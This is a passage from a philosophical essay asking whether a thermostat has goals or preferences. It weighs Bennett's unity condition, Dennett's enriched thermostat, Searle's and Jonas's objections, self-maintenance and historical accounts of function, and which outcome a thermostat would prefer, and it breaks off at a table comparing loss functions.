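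The second row describes an animal that never makes mistakes, but a real one sometimes digs at an empty burrow, where nothing it can do will bring food. To allow for this, Bennett introduces a "comparison set" of environments that are relevantly similar to the actual one, given the animal's senses, and in which the animal can do something to get food. The animal then has to move in a way that would probably bring food if its actual environment belonged to the set. Burrows with rabbits in them smell much like the empty one, and digging works there, so the failed dig still counts as seeking food.

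A harder case is an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes at windblown bits of bark. It may want flies and mistake the bark for them, or it may want anything small and dark, in which case it is never mistaken. Dennett would settle this by asking what evolution selected the behaviour for. Bennett looks at the rest of the animal's life. According to Bennett, if it also catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then its goal is flies and it snapped at the bark by mistake.

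### How the thermostat fails

Bennett applies the condition to a thermostat set to 68 °F (20 °C). We could say that it does what it can to keep the room near 68, or that its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70, which we can explain without mentioning 68 as a goal. Since a single mechanical account covers the same behavior as the single account in terms of a goal, he thinks we should reject the goal.

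*Cognitive ethology* contains a test for whether an animal has a particular goal. Suppose an animal makes a certain movement whenever it meets a certain smell, and this usually gets it away from leopards. To find out whether escaping from leopards is its goal, Bennett would give it evidence of leopards without the smell, and put it where only some other movement would save it. We can test a thermostat in both ways. If we seal its sensor in a box at 22 °C and let the room get cold, the heater stays off because the thermostat has no other way of detecting the cold. If we break the heater, the contact closes and nothing else happens. The rule about the switch holds in both cases, but "it gets the room to 20 °C" is false in both.

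In William Powers's test for a controlled variable, the same box counted in the thermostat's favour, but it also shows that the thermostat's control depends entirely on a single clue.

Bennett concludes that the description of the thermostat as having a goal is false, not just unnecessary. An unnecessary description can still be true, so he needs a further premise, that beliefs and desires are nothing if they don't explain behaviour. His evidence is how we react when we discover a simple mechanism behind behaviour. When a chameleon flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, we naturally say that it wanted the fly. If we then learn that one simple mechanism connects the fly's position with the tongue's movement, Bennett expects us to say, "Oh, so that's all it was!"

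Bennett's argument counts against treating the thermostat's goal as a separate explanation of why the heater comes on. Many people would probably accept its premise, but someone who says "it wants 20 °C" only to report a pattern in the room's temperature doesn't have to.

### Whether this avoids triviality and circularity

Any behaviour fits some outcome, which is the triviality problem. The unity condition deals with this by requiring the outcome to group cases that no mechanical description groups together. All four wirings of the two-reading thermostat fail this condition, including the normal one, because each follows a short rule linking readings to outputs. The erratic thermostat also fails, because its supposed agenda only listed the results of what it did.

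In *Agents and Devices*, the thermostat's goal and its mechanism were about equally simple explanations. Bennett breaks the tie in favour of the mechanism because mechanical concepts are more basic and apply more widely. Temperature and contact also help explain bridges and kettles, whereas "wants 20 °C" explains at most a few devices.

The definition isn't circular, even though the goal appears both in what the situations have in common and in what the movements have in common. It uses food only to mean stuff that the animal eats, so we can find out whether digging would bring it some without deciding what it wants. "It seeks food" also leads to predictions that could be wrong, for example that an animal we have seen run and climb will dig when digging is the only way to get food.

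Bennett noticed a gap here that he had overlooked in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976). An example is Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. They are the only cities he knows that elect their governments by wards. The generalisation about wards covers all his hatreds but explains none of them, and it gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city. Similarly, an animal might contain many mechanisms that happen to bring it food, and we could infer nothing about the others from those we had observed.

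So there must be a reason, other than coincidence, that one animal contains all these mechanisms. Evolution can provide one, if the mechanisms persisted in the animal's ancestors because they brought food. So can a designer who put them in for that purpose, or the animal's own ability to learn which movements bring food. The explanation is then not circular, because it lets us infer mechanisms we haven't seen from those we have.

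The condition also lets us avoid deciding whether a thermostat wants 20 °C, or wants 17 °C and reads 3 degrees too low. Bennett says that a vending machine that takes two countries' coins is too simple to make errors, so we needn't decide which coins it accepts in error. We can say the same of the thermostat. The question does arise for animals, but they do enough for us to test the answers, as with the fly and the bark.

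Like Dennett, he rules out the possibility of an animal that hates food but always blunders into it. In his view, it is true by definition that animals do what they think will get them what they want.

### Improving the thermostat

Dennett's argument starts from the same simplicity. He points out that a thermostat's inner state isn't specifically about heat, because the same control mechanism, attached to other parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines connecting it to more of the world, with an eye that recognises people huddled up and shivering, an ear so people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. Then he lets it choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. The more he adds, the harder it becomes to use the device for anything but heating,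 and the more definitely its states are about heat.

Dennett doesn't say where a goal begins, because he sees "no magic moment" in the series. We can apply Bennett's condition at each step, with two plainer additions, a second thermometer and a spare heater:

| Added part | What a mechanical account needs | Unity condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | One rule: close the contact below 19.5 °C | Not met |
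| Second thermometer | One rule, about the average reading | Not met |
| Detector for shivering | A second rule with the same output | Not met |
| Spare heater for when the first fails | A third rule | Hardly met |
| Ear that follows ordinary speech | Rules for a great many different remarks | Begins to be met |
| Geography | More rules, for places and dates | Met more fully |
| Buying fuel, checking for draughts | Many rules for movements of different kinds | Met for inputs and outputs |

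The first additions to the thermostat change little. Bennett suggests that a mechanical explanation may be better than one citing a single goal, even if the mechanical one needs two or three generalisations. A shivering detector would therefore be just one more switch, as would an ear that recognised only the word "cold".

A device that understands speech, by contrast, can respond to "It's freezing in here", "Who left the window open?" and "I can't feel my feet", which don't sound alike and belong together only because each is evidence that somebody is cold. Its only response may still be to close a contact, but Bennett doesn't require both the inputs and the responses to vary. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke had objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still be trying to catch them. Bennett replies that the creature satisfies his condition if many different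 clues set off its one technique, but that if only one clue does, he sees no strong reason to credit it with a goal.

By the last step, the improved thermostat also responds when the heating fails, for example by ordering fuel or looking for a draught. Bennett says that with a real food-seeker we can predict, "It will go after that rabbit somehow." We could similarly predict that this device will warm the room somehow, but that would be a poor prediction about an ordinary wall thermostat.

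The thermostat's exact goal is less clear. It might be to keep the room near 20 °C or to keep people from being cold. Bennett discusses a similar question about monkeys, whose warning cry might be meant to make other monkeys climb trees or to make them believe that a leopard is nearby. To decide between two possible goals, we would have to find cases where they would lead to different behavior. For the thermostat, these would include an empty room in January and a feverish visitor who shivers at 23 °C.

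Dennett concludes from the series that we have a kinship with the thermostat. Bennett agrees that things satisfy his condition to different degrees, but adds that some do not satisfy it at all. The original thermostat does not, because it has only one rule and so there is nothing for a goal to unite.

### Looking for the goal inside

A related view is that a goal has to exist inside the system. The system must represent an outcome, predict what its possible actions would lead to, and choose an action based on those predictions. A thermostat does not meet these conditions. Even if its lever represents 20 °C, no part of the device predicts what would happen if the contact stayed open.

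Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that moves forward while sweeping a camera from side to side. When part of the image is blue enough, the robot fires a laser at that spot and moves on. Anyone who watched it would say that its goal was to rid the world of blue objects. But if the robot is in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram, it keeps firing at the hologram, without effect, and ignores the projector. If someone covers the camera with a lens that reverses colours, the robot starts shooting yellow things and doesn't resist the lens or correct for it.

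Alexander adds a module with human intelligence that understands projectors, but the robot still shoots the same things because the module isn't connected to the laser. He also rejects the idea that the robot has a more complicated goal, such as minimising whatever its camera currently registers as blue, except in holograms. That would be like drawing a wiggly line through every point on a graph. In his words, the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

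Bennett's condition gives the same result, since one kind of image leads to one kind of movement. The laser has to point in different directions, but so does the chameleon's tongue, and Bennett lets a single mechanism have a few adjustable settings. The thermostat's lever is one such setting.

The two views differ on another robot, which Wei Dai proposed in a comment on the essay. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and gives blue cells a negative score. It behaves exactly like Alexander's robot, but it chooses each shot for its predicted result. If a goal requires internal search, Dai's robot has a goal, but by Bennett's condition neither robot does.

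We can build a thermostat that uses an equation for the room's temperature and a second sensor outdoors to predict how warm the room will be in an hour with the heater on and with it off. It then chooses whichever setting brings the room nearer to 20 °C. If it is −10 °C outside and the room is at 21 °C, it turns the heater on, while an ordinary thermostat would wait. If somebody connects a cooling unit and we correct the equation accordingly, the thermostat also leaves that unit off in a cold room, as Charles Taylor's formula requires.

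But as long as the equation stays the same, all this searching comes to a short rule. The two predictions are always about 4.5 degrees apart, so "on" wins whenever the prediction for "off" is below about 17.7 °C. In terms of the two readings, the heater comes on when

$$T < 21.7 - 0.22\,T_{out}$$

and a simple circuit with two sensors could follow this rule without predicting anything. By Bennett's condition, the searching thermostat then has no more of a goal than the circuit.

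Bennett would also ascribe goals in some cases where the opposing view would not. He imagines animals that never learn but have a vast stock of fixed instincts, each suited to a different way of getting food. He doubts that such animals exist, but if they did, he would ascribe goals to them even though they don't search for anything. He doesn't claim that his condition is sufficient, however, and suggests that whether an animal has beliefs and desires may also depend on what happens between input and output.

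Dennett would object to starting with a system's internal parts. He thinks a part counts as a representation because of its role in regulating behaviour that we already understand in terms of beliefs and desires. Dai's robot gives this some support. Its model contains a "blue", but commenters couldn't agree whether the robot wanted fewer blue objects in the world or just fewer blue cells in its grid, so finding a search inside it doesn't tell us what the search is about.

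### Objections from brains, degrees and vocabulary

If mechanism rules out goals, it seems people have none either, since brains are mechanisms too. Charles Taylor held that purpose, as he understood it, is incompatible with causal explanation. In *Charles Taylor on purpose and causation*, Sher (1975) argues that even if Taylor's analysis of purpose were right, all actions could still have causes.

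Bennett's argument doesn't require physical explanations and explanations by goals to be incompatible. He assumes that every movement an animal makes has a physical explanation, and that this explanation is deeper than one by goals. But he claims that no single physical explanation covers all and only the occasions when the animal seeks food. Descartes had argued that a machine couldn't act as flexibly as a person, because it would need a separate physical arrangement for each kind of action. Bennett agrees that it would need a great many mechanisms, but concludes that we have that many inside us, which is possible because they can share most of their matter.

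We usually don't know how an animal works. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought Bennett had implied that an animal could lose its goals when somebody discovered the mechanism. Bennett answers that if there is a single mechanism, the animal never had the goal, whether or not anyone has found the mechanism. On this view the tenant and the engineer get the same answer about the thermostat, which was hard to ensure when a goal depended on its usefulness to an observer.

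Since the condition comes in degrees, some cases will be unclear. Bennett calls a goal "so-so" where a few mechanisms are involved and fully legitimate where there are thousands. There may be no yes-or-no answer for a beetle, but this doesn't change the answer for the thermostat.

The objection about vocabulary is more difficult. Whether one rule covers an animal's behaviour may depend on what words we allow in the rule. We could invent a word, say "blick", for every sight, sound and smell that leads the food-seeking animal to act, and then say that it responds to a single kind of stimulus. If "blick" is short for "evidence of food", the rule is not an alternative to explaining the behaviour by a goal, because it mentions food. But we could also define "blick" by listing the hundreds of stimuli. To exclude the list, we would have to say that its members don't form a real kind, and that requires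 an account of which kinds are real. Armstrong and Mindermann faced the same difficulty when they had to assume a "reasonable" programming language.

Bennett has part of an answer. An animal's senses, not our words, determine what counts as a single sensory kind for it. Situations in which another animal is frightened may look quite different to us, but if an animal can smell fear, they form one sensory kind for that animal. This gives us something to investigate, though it leaves open how similar two smells must be to count as one.

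In a thermostat, a single coil detects the cold, whatever we call it. The average energy of the air molecules is enough to say what cold rooms have in common, without mentioning 20 °C as a goal. This holds even if an opponent describes the air molecule by molecule, so that no two cold rooms are alike.

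## The view that a preference needs something at stake for the system

According to the last of the four positions, a system has a preference only if things can go better or worse for the system itself, and a thermostat's goal comes from its owner. The improved device that buys its own fuel would answer Bennett's complaint that a thermostat does too little, but on this view it would still have no preference, because it would lose nothing if the family moved away and the house froze.

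### Searle's complaint

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, objected to McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. People do say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature and that an automatic door knows when to open. Searle explains that tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to describe them in words that really apply to us.

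Intentionality is the philosophers' term for the way a belief or desire is about something. In Searle's view, a person's intentionality is intrinsic, while a computer's exists only in the minds of the people who program and use it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he used the term "as-if intentionality" for cases like a dry lawn that somebody calls thirsty. Whitmer recalls in *Concluding Remarks* that, in discussion, Searle's distinction between intrinsic and "observer-relative" intentionality caused more controversy than anything else in Whitmer's paper.

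Searle thinks that a science of the mind has to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. If thermostats have beliefs, "the mind is everywhere" and the science no longer has a distinct subject. The distinction also cannot depend on the observer, because then anyone could treat hurricanes as having minds and people as having none.

Searle admits that he is asserting rather than arguing that thermostats have no beliefs. He does ask the reader to think for a minute about what a real belief would involve, such as content that could be true or false, and the possibility of being strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. A thermostat has nothing with most of these features, but a frog presumably has no superstitious beliefs either, so the list is too strict a test for having beliefs.

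Whether Searle's charge about the lost subject is fair depends on how much McCarthy was claiming. Searle's target is the claim that thermostats have beliefs in exactly the sense that our spouses and children do, and the charge is fair against that claim. But a theory that put thermostats at the bottom of a scale could still say what is special about people, just as biologists count bacteria as alive and can still say what is special about whales.

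### The candle and the capsule

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him and that he had never meant that telephones and light switches have beliefs. The sentence Searle quotes supports McCarthy, since it mentions only machines "capable of problem solving performance", a description Searle extended to most of the machines in the room.

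McCarthy's example is a child who learns that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The example supports the claim that this description is useful, since the child can apply what they already know about fooling people. Searle could accept all of this. He never denied that such talk is natural or that children follow it, only that it shows anything about the thermostat, and the candle example doesn't settle that question. When the furnace goes off and the room cools, the family suffers from the cold, not the thermostat.

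Dennett disputes the idea that a machine's goals are only borrowed from people. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has a robot built to carry their hibernation capsule until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with rivals, and nobody can foresee what that will take, so it must form its own plans. By Searle's standard, all its goals are borrowed from the sleeper. But Dennett thinks we are in the same position, because natural selection built us to carry our genes. If a robot can't have real goals because it was built for something else's benefit, then we can't have them either.

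Searle's defenders can answer that natural selection has no purposes, so we can't have borrowed ours from it as a thermostat borrows its owner's. Dennett could reply that real purposes then arose from a process that had none, and it would be odd if they couldn't also arise from a designer who has them. I think Dennett has the stronger argument on this point. A goal that came from a designer may still belong to the device. But the case for saying his robot has its own goals rests on its coping with centuries of surprises, and a wall thermostat responds only to temperature changes at its coil.

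Searle allows that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he leaves it to science to find out what those powers are. So we don't know from his standard what to look for in a thermostat. The philosopher Hans Jonas had already suggested something more definite to look for.

### Needs

Jonas attacked cybernetics in the early 1950s, soon after Wiener had made the word famous. His main criticism, as Sachs (2022) summarizes it in *Naturalized Teleology*, was that cybernetics has no concept of need, concern or interest. Jonas accepted that animals contain feedback loops, but he thought that an animal acts because it needs something and may not get it, which the loops leave out. He called the condition of living things "needful freedom", because an organism is separate from its surroundings but constantly depends on them.

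Jonas begins with a torpedo that a human pilot steers, where the purpose is plainly the pilot's. He then replaces the pilot with a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder. The regulator is another mechanical part, and it can't resist running down any more than the other parts can. Jonas therefore sees no reason to credit it with a purpose, or to think that the purpose passes to the torpedo as a whole.

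Suppose someone who hates being cold sits by the heater with a thermometer and works the switch by hand. If we replace that person with a thermostat's coil and screw, the switching continues, but nobody in the loop hates being cold any more. Reaching 20 °C is then a success only for whoever lives there, because the coil has nothing at stake.

A defender of feedback will say that Jonas has assumed his conclusion. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it makes if controls replace a driver, and Jonas answers that the purpose has gone, which is the point in dispute. But the torpedo does show that a system can hit its target without doing well. A torpedo blows up when it hits its target, which would be the worst outcome for it if it had any interest in its own survival.

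Jonas also thought that science could never detect needs. A being who knew all of physics and nothing else would see atoms gathering and dispersing, and would have no reason to single out an organism as one thing. We can do so because we are alive and know from the inside what that is like. This makes his view hard to test. Sachs rejects the claim that science can't detect needs. He argues that recent theoretical biology can explain them by how a living system is organised, as long as the explanation uses a different kind of loop from the thermostat's, one that produces and repairs the parts that keep it going.

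### Three conditions for an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turn this idea into a definition of an agent in *Defining Agency* (2009). They complain that most definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, rely on words like "goal" and "action" that nobody has defined. Under their own definition, an agent must set itself apart from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and act by a norm that it generates itself.

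Barandiaran and colleagues look for a boundary that the system itself produces, because an observer can draw one anywhere. They find it in a network of processes where each process depends on another in the network, makes another possible, and would run down on its own. A cell's chemistry is such a network, and it includes the reactions that build the cell's membrane.

A thermostat's parts do not produce or sustain one another. The coil does not make the screw, and it remains a coil if we put it in a drawer. The current warms the air, but the warm air then stops the current instead of sustaining it. We had to choose whether "the thermostat" meant the wall unit, the heating system or the heated room, because nothing in the device settles this. Barandiaran and colleagues say the same of clocks and most robots, whose parts are mechanically connected but count as one system because of what somebody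 uses them for.

**Being a source of activity.** The 1943 paper on feedback asked whether the system supplies the energy, which made a soaring bird passive. Barandiaran and colleagues think a test of energy gets the bird wrong, since small movements of its wings determine where the wind takes it. So they ask whether the system changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other:

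$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

$S$ is the state of the system and $E$ is the state of its surroundings. Each changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions $Q$. The last equation breaks the symmetry, because for some interval $T$ the system's own state changes one of the conditions, $p$. For example, someone who dives off a cliff obeys the same physics on the way down as someone who falls off it, but the diver's own muscles caused the change from standing to falling.

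The thermostat largely meets this requirement. In the equation for the heated room, the switch $u$ is one of the conditions, and the state of the coil changes it from 0 to 1. However, Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable. They also require that the system as a whole drive the change and that the change help keep the system going.

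On this view, an agent must have a norm of its own, meaning a standard it can fail to meet. A planet has no such norm, because it can't fail to follow the law of gravity. A cell's norm comes from its own precariousness, since its network of reactions can continue under some conditions but not others. A thermostat set to 20 °C has no comparable stake in that temperature. Its coil lasts just as well at 5 °C, and whoever moved the lever chose the setting. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside should not serve as a model of agency.

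The first five rows of this table are their own test cases, and the last applies the conditions to the thermostat:

| System | Marks itself off | Source of the activity | Norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
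| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No | No |

The thermostat and furnace produce the warmth, but only the kitten needs it.

### What self-maintenance settles, and what it lets in

The standard of self-maintenance breaks the circle between "error" and "correction". A bacterium with its wiring reversed would swim away from sugar, and the best-output formula would give it the agenda "away from sugar". By the standard of self-maintenance, it is making a mistake, because it will starve whether or not anyone is watching. The definition also mentions only processes, dependence and continuation, so Barandiaran and colleagues can fairly claim that it doesn't presuppose agency. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still defends the approach and holds that in agents,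 norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

Yet "the bacterium will stop existing unless it finds sugar" doesn't imply "it ought to find sugar". Barandiaran and colleagues connect the two by saying that the organism must act for the sake of its own continued existence. But someone may doubt that ceasing to exist is bad for a bacterium, and the chemistry doesn't show that it is.

A candle flame strengthens this doubt. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the wax vaporises and burns, giving off more heat. Each process depends on another, so the flame seems to set itself apart from its surroundings much as a cell does. A defender can reply that a flame doesn't regulate anything and burns the same way however close it is to going out. But the braided wick of a modern candle curls over as it gets longer, so that its tip burns away. This keeps the flame about the same size,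 yet hardly anyone thinks the flame has an interest in its wick.

A heating system can even have something like a stake. Many gas heaters have a pilot flame that warms a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces a current when it is hot. The current holds the gas valve open, and the gas feeds the flame. If the flame goes out, the valve shuts and somebody has to relight the pilot. If such a heater runs on butane from a bottle in the same room, the pilot burns only while the room stays above freezing, because butane stops evaporating at about 0 °C. On a cold night, the pilot therefore depends on the thermostat to keep the room warm enough.

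Take a night at −10 °C with the room at 18 °C. A normal thermostat turns the heater on, and the room cools only towards 15 °C. A reversed thermostat leaves it off. By the equation for the room, the temperature then reaches 0 °C after

$$5\ln\frac{18+10}{0+10} \approx 5.1 \text{ h}$$

and the system has put itself out of action. So there is now a standard, independent of anybody's wishes, by which the reversed wiring fails and the normal wiring succeeds. The standard is "above freezing", though, and the 20 °C on the lever plays no part in it.

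Few people would accept that a butane bottle turned the heating into an agent, and Barandiaran and colleagues have a way to exclude this case. In a footnote, they say that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the system is in, acts on the system as an outside constraint. A thermostat with its lever at 20 is such a subsystem. But this argument could also rule out an animal's reflexes, which also work independently of the rest of the body. Barandiaran and colleagues list the status of reflexes among their unsolved problems.

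### A history in place of a stake

Other philosophers base the standard on a thing's history. Ruth Millikan set out this approach in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, a heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which is part of why hearts exist now. A deformed heart that can't pump still has this function, so the account allows for failure.

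Thermostats have the kind of history that Millikan's account requires. Engineers designed them to hold rooms at a chosen temperature, and factories keep making them because earlier ones succeeded. The account also allows the chosen temperature to vary. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, so on a brown branch its function is to turn brown. Likewise, a thermostat has the function of holding the room at whatever temperature its lever indicates, so with the lever at 20 its function is to hold 20 °C.

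This settles several cases that behaviour left open. The reversed thermostat is faulty and does not have an unusual goal. The one with the bent coil, which holds the room at 14 °C when its lever is set to 20 °C, is failing to hold the room at 20 °C rather than succeeding at 14 °C. We no longer have to consider a device that wants to avoid 20 °C but always reaches it by mistake, because nobody designed one.

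A corkscrew has a function but does nothing by itself, so having a function isn't enough for having a goal. A system that has both the right history and a working feedback loop has something closer to a goal, and anyone who requires no more than that can say that the thermostat has one. Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) explains why the thermostat's goal might still be borrowed from its engineers. They connected the coil to the furnace because the coil's bending indicates the temperature, so the coil's job depends on what they wanted. When an animal learns, a state inside it comes to control a movement because of what that state indicates, and no engineer makes the connection.

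Accounts that base purposes on history have trouble with things that have no history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by coincidence, an exact copy of him. The copy talks and eats as Davidson did, but it has no past, so on Millikan's account none of its parts has a function and it has no purposes. Millikan accepts this. The result is tolerable for a thermostat. If a storm in a scrapyard happened to throw together a coil, a screw and some wire, we could accept that the thing wasn't for anything. It is much harder to believe that a man who has just appeared in a swamp and is screaming to get out doesn't want to get out.

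*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) avoids the problem for artefacts by reversing the explanation. A tool has a function because it contributes to some agent's goal, so the scrapyard thermostat gets the usual function as soon as somebody hangs it on a wall and relies on it. But this means an artefact's purpose comes from agents by definition, so we need a separate account of those agents.

The standards of history and self-maintenance can also conflict. A male honeybee dies when he mates, so mating fails the standard of survival even though it is what his ancestors' success fitted him to do. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that survival of the body isn't the only kind of self-maintenance, since they allow that habits and social practices can sustain themselves too. But the more kinds they allow, the easier it is to find one that any given act serves, which brings back the triviality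 problem.

### The man who turns on radios

All these accounts assume that a disposition to bring something about becomes a preference once we add the right background. The philosopher Warren Quinn questions this with an example in "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993). He imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, but not in order to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thinks this state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, and that a desire would give him one only if it involved seeing something good about the radio's being on.

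The man who turns on radios is rather like a thermostat, but he meets more of the conditions proposed for having a preference. He is alive, so he passes the test of self-maintenance. We can suppose that he looks for the plug, changes the batteries and asks for the key to a locked room. His movements then have only their goal in common, so he meets Bennett's condition as well. If even he doesn't want the radios on, a thermostat doesn't want a warm room. He also shows that having something at stake in general isn't enough, because many things matter to him but none of them depends on the radios.

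Dispositionalists, who think that desires are dispositions to act, have a good answer to part of this. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this definition the man does want the radios on, though the desire is pointless. People do have pointless desires. Someone who goes back for the third time to check a locked door wants to check it, and may agree that there is no reason to. Dispositionalists can accept that a desire needn't give anyone a reason, as Quinn's example shows, and still keep their definition.

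The example also feels strange because Quinn describes so little of the man. Somebody who wants a thing is usually disposed not only to get it but also to think about it when it isn't there, give up other things for it, and feel disappointed when they fail. We would readily say that the man wanted a silent radio in the next street on if he lay awake over it. If he turned radios on and never thought about them again, the dispositionalist could say that he had only a small part of what we normally call a desire. A thermostat has a smaller part still, since it closes one contact when its coil is cold and has no further dispositions about the room.

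## Which outcome a thermostat would prefer

If a thermostat prefers something, we still have to say what. The usual answer is a room at 20 °C, but it might instead be a state of the switch, a temperature at the sensor, or the comfort of the occupants. These normally occur together, so watching the thermostat work doesn't tell us which one it prefers.

### A lamp beside the sensor

Somebody puts a lamp on the shelf under the thermostat, and it keeps the sensor 3 °C warmer than the rest of the room. The heater now comes on when the room falls below 16.5 °C and goes off when it rises above 17.5 °C. When it is 5 °C outside, the candidates separate like this:

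| Candidate | Without the lamp | With the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Closed 60% of the time | Closed 48% of the time |
| Sensor | Near 20 °C | Near 20 °C |
| Room | Near 20 °C | Near 17 °C |
| Occupants dressed for 20 °C | Comfortable | Chilly |

Only the temperature at the sensor stays the same, so if the thermostat is getting what it prefers, it prefers a particular temperature at the sensor, not a room at 20 °C, a comfortable family, or a switch that stays closed for a fixed share of the day.

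The conclusion depends on the "if" clause. As with the hot oven wall, we could instead say that the thermostat prefers a room at 20 °C and that the lamp has caused it to misread the temperature. Unlike the badly calibrated thermostat, this one works correctly.

Assuming that the thermostat always succeeds rules out too many possible preferences. If we bend the coil, the thermostat holds its sensor near 14 °C, so its preference can't be about the sensor's temperature either. We might then suppose it prefers a certain gap between the coil and the screw, but a speck of metal on the screw would close the circuit before the coil arrived, which rules out the gap too. Eventually we are back to the trivial goal of doing whatever the device does.

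If the thermostat can be wrong about the room, it can also be wrong about the occupants, so many different preferences could explain its behaviour. It might prefer the occupants to be comfortable and falsely believe that 20 °C suits everybody, or it might prefer them to sleep well and believe that 20 °C helps them do so.

There is at least some evidence that comfort is not the outcome a thermostat would prefer. An ordinary thermostat does the same thing whether the occupants are wearing coats or swimming costumes, and it has no part that could register the difference. Engineers who want a device to take comfort into account have to add something. *Reef* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2017), for example, combines models of thermal comfort with a thermostat that recommends schedules and set points to its users. The argument is weaker against the room's temperature as the preferred outcome, because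 the coil does register that temperature unless something like a lamp interferes.

### Near things and distant things

Fred Dretske worked on the same problem for beliefs and perceptions. A sensor responds to a distant thing only by responding to something nearer, so why should its state be about the distant thing rather than the nearer one?

Part of Dretske's answer concerns function. As Feser (2010) explains it, a doorbell that rings because of a fault still "means" that somebody is pressing the button, since we gave it the job of signalling that. Dretske hoped that biological needs could give natural sensors jobs without anyone assigning them. His example was a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field points downwards as well as north, so bacteria that follow it swim away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them.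 If we hold a bar magnet over them, they swim up into that water and die.

A magnet can lead a bacterium away from safe water if the bacterium navigates by magnetic field. The sensor may still be working correctly if its job is only to detect the direction of the field around it. The bacterium needs safe water, but it usually gets there by following the field, so we can't tell from this need whether the sensor represents the water or the field. A thermostat's history leaves the same doubt. Earlier models sold because they kept rooms warm, and they kept rooms warm because their coils responded to the air touching them. The coil could therefore represent the temperature of the room or only of that air.

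The philosopher Dan Lloyd tried to solve the problem by adding sensors. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994) describes his imaginary creature, Squint, which must move towards light to survive. Squint has two light detectors whose fields of view overlap, and it moves only when both fire. A single light in the overlap would set off both. Two separate lights could too, but Lloyd counts them as two events and thinks such coincidences are rarer. He concludes that Squint's signal represents one light in the overlap.

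We can build a thermostat on this plan, with sensors on opposite walls and a heater that runs only when both are cold. A cold coil on one wall doesn't make the other coil cold, so the signal can't be about either coil alone. The nearest single thing that cools both is a cold room. This improves on one coil but doesn't solve the problem of the lamp. The lit sensor stays warm until the room has fallen to 16.5 °C, so the room still sits near 17 °C.

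Lloyd also allows devices that follow the majority of their sensors. With three sensors, the device follows the two away from the lamp, and the room stays near 20 °C. The condition "at least two of the three sensors are near 20 °C" then fully explains what the device does, though no particular sensor's temperature does. But if a second lamp warmed another sensor, that condition would still hold while the room went back to 17 °C.

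Lloyd would say that "at least two of the three sensors" isn't a single natural event the way a warm room is. He bases this distinction on how our conceptual scheme divides the world into wholes and parts, so a critic can ask why that scheme should determine what a thermostat's signal is about. Aizawa thinks Lloyd's conditions are too weak and assign the wrong objects to some representations.

Dretske also considered several input channels, but he added learning. A thermostat might learn to use frost on the window as a sign of cold, and later the sound of somebody dragging a blanket out of a cupboard. The list of things it responds to keeps changing, but they all indicate that the room is cold, so the room's temperature is a better candidate than any fixed list of readings.

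Slater argues in *A Causal Naturalizing Semantics* that learning still doesn't guarantee that misrepresentation is possible. One worry is that we can extend the list to include everything the device has learned or ever could learn to use. This is an unnatural thing to be about, but we need another reason to exclude it. The philosopher de Sá Pereira agrees with Tyler Burge that the trouble starts earlier, because applying the idea of representation to bacteria already makes it trivial.

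An ordinary thermostat has one coil and learns nothing, so neither proposal gives us a reason to choose the room over the coil. Since a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, Dennett suggested we might say only that it believes some A is too F, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K. This avoids claiming too much for the device, but it leaves open whether A is the room or the coil, which is what we wanted to know.

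### Ranking 18 against 23

Without the lamp, the room and the sensor are at the same temperature, so perhaps we can make progress without deciding between them. To prefer an outcome is at least to rank it above others, so we can ask how a thermostat set to 20 °C ranks the other temperatures.

It heats a room at 18 °C and doesn't heat one at 23 °C. It seems to follow that both are worse than 20 °C, but not which of the two is worse. Here are two ways of scoring them, with a higher loss for a worse temperature:

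| Temperature | Loss of 1 per degree either way | Loss of 2 per degree below, 1 above |
|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 2 | 4 |
| 20 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 23 °C | 3 | 3 |

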